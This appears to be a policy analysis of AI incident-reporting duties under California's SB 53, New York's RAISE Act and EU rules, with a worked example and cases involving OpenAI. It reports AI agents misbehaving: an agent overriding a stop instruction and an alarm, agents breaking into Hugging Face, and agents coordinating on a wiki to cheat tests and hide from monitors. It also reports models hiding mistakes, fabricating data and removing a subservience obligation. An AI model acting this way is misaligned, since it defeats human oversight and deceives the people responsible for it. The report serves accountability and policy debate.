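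The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report, either separately or as part of a system card, that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

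Developers above the computing threshold, whatever their size, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it need not explain the cause.

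New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53, and its incident report has the same four parts, according to IRMI. But the deadline for reporting is 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the final rules work this way, a company that investigates slowly will have more time to report.

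### Who receives what

| Recipient | Document | Applies from | Opacity it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Technical documentation and logs of high-risk systems | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 | Missing documentation |
| Regulators | Technical documentation of general-purpose models | Aug 2025 | Missing documentation |
| Regulators | Incident reports on the most capable models | EU Aug 2025, California Jan 2026, New York Jan 2027 | Missing documentation; in the EU, sometimes decision logic |
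| Business customers | Instructions for high-risk systems | Dec 2027 or Aug 2028 | Missing documentation |
| Business customers | Abilities and limits of general-purpose models | Aug 2025 | Missing documentation |
| Public | Summary of training content | Aug 2025 | Missing documentation |
| Public | Risk framework and transparency report | California Jan 2026, New York Jan 2027 | Missing documentation |
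| Person affected | Explanation of a decision | Dec 2027 in practice | Decision logic |

None of these duties requires repeatable training. The EU's technical documentation must describe the training method and data but need not include seeds or checkpoints, so a provider could comply fully and still be unable to repeat its own model's training.

The public also receives much less information than regulators do. An outsider investigating a failure in Europe can read the summary of training content but has no general right to see the technical documentation or the incident report.

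### A worked example

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases a model in February 2027. The model is large enough for all these laws to apply, and the developer has signed the EU code. On 15 March an agent built on the model ignores an instruction to stop and overrides an alarm at a Belgian chemical plant, and a worker dies. The developer learns of this on 3 May, when the plant's investigators get in touch.

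| Date | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| By release | EU: complete the technical documentation, the information for customers, the public training summary and a safety report for the AI Office. California: publish the framework and the transparency report. |
| 4 May | California: alert a suitable authority, if the incident still poses an imminent risk to life. |
| 13 May | EU: send the first report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. |
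| 18 May | California: report to the Office of Emergency Services. |
| 10 June | EU: send an update if the incident is unresolved, then at least every four weeks. |
| 30 August | EU: send the final report, if the developer resolved the incident on 1 July. |

New York would also expect a report by 6 May if the developer decided on the first day that the event qualified.

To write the reports, the developer needs the exact model version and its change history, the agent's prompts and actions, the filters' logs, the pre-release risk assessment, and a record of what each staff member learned and when. The first reports require only some of these records, but the EU's root-cause analysis requires nearly all of them.

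If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days, it deleted those from 15 March in April, though the plant might have its own copy. Neither SB 53 nor the Act's rules for general-purpose models set a minimum period for keeping prompts and outputs, so the developer could meet every deadline and still be unable to explain why the agent ignored the instruction.

### Testing compliance from outside

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, used published documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, covering cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to placing each new model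 in one of three risk tiers in each category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not give these tiers.

OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replies that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control.

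Anyone can easily confirm that the tiers are missing, but it is harder to say which duty OpenAI broke, if any. If it never assigned tiers, it apparently broke SB 53's requirement to follow its own framework. If it assigned them privately, its compliance depends on whether its system cards adequately summarised the assessments and results. The law allows companies to redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe and justify what they removed. OpenAI's defence is weakest on loss of control, because a rating under the older framework does not include an assessment of that risk and so cannot substitute for one.

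Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it is unclear whether the attorney general has acted on the allegation. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions a reported investigation by the attorney general, but it concerns a separate matter, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its critics had misread its framework but admitted the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). SB 53 makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves, so vague promises are safer for them than precise ones.

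Regulators can find out more than a watchdog can. The EU's amendments let the AI Office investigate most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office's officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. By contrast, OpenAI set the terms of the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan reports that the review covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week.

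### Incidents below the thresholds

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
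- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

The table applies these definitions and the EU's to earlier cases, as if the current rules had been fully in force at the time. These are judgements based on the wording of the definitions, and no authority has ruled on them.

| Case | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
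|---|---|---|
| The lender's skewed file | Probably not | No |
| Dutch childcare-benefit model | Probably, as unlawful discrimination | No |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Probably not, without evidence of serious harm | No |
| Anthropic's three serving faults | No | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it meets the deception test |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | Unclear | Only if it meets the deception test |

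In the last case, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board. Nolan cites independent researchers who found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide from human monitors. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not cover such events. He is probably right, although hiding from monitors comes close to meeting California's deception test. In Europe, The Next Web found that the case did not fit the code's categories cleanly, but the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI, without saying when.

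OpenAI disclosed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. It then promised a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). They included models hiding mistakes and making up data, according to Constantin (*"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, 2026). In one incident, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026).

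Most of these would probably fall below the legal thresholds, so OpenAI's scheme includes some incidents that the laws don't cover. It also informs the public, whereas California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But OpenAI decides which incidents qualify, and it can change or miss its own deadlines without a penalty. This would be different if it wrote the deadlines into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

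### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The wiki incident is good evidence that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked the company whether there were similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer. Other developers could have used the information to check whether their own agents were doing the same.

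Companies' objections about trade secrets and security are stronger against publication than against confidential reports to a regulator. SB 53 partly addresses them by allowing redactions if the company keeps the full text for five years, but the public may learn very little. From January 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of incidents with names removed, which will help people count incidents but not investigate them.

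Cost matters more for small companies. The EU will let small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form for technical documentation. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, and preparing a few reports is a minor expense for them. Even so, lawmakers removed some of the bill's more demanding parts. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York cut its maximum for a first violation by the same amount, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

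The risk of box-ticking is harder to answer. Seven of the items in California's transparency report are basic facts such as the developer's website, the release date and the supported languages. A company can supply all of them without helping anyone understand a failure. The Midas Project could check whether OpenAI had published risk tiers, but it could not have checked whether a published tier was correct. An independent reviewer would need access to the underlying tests to do that, and the abandoned audits might have provided it.
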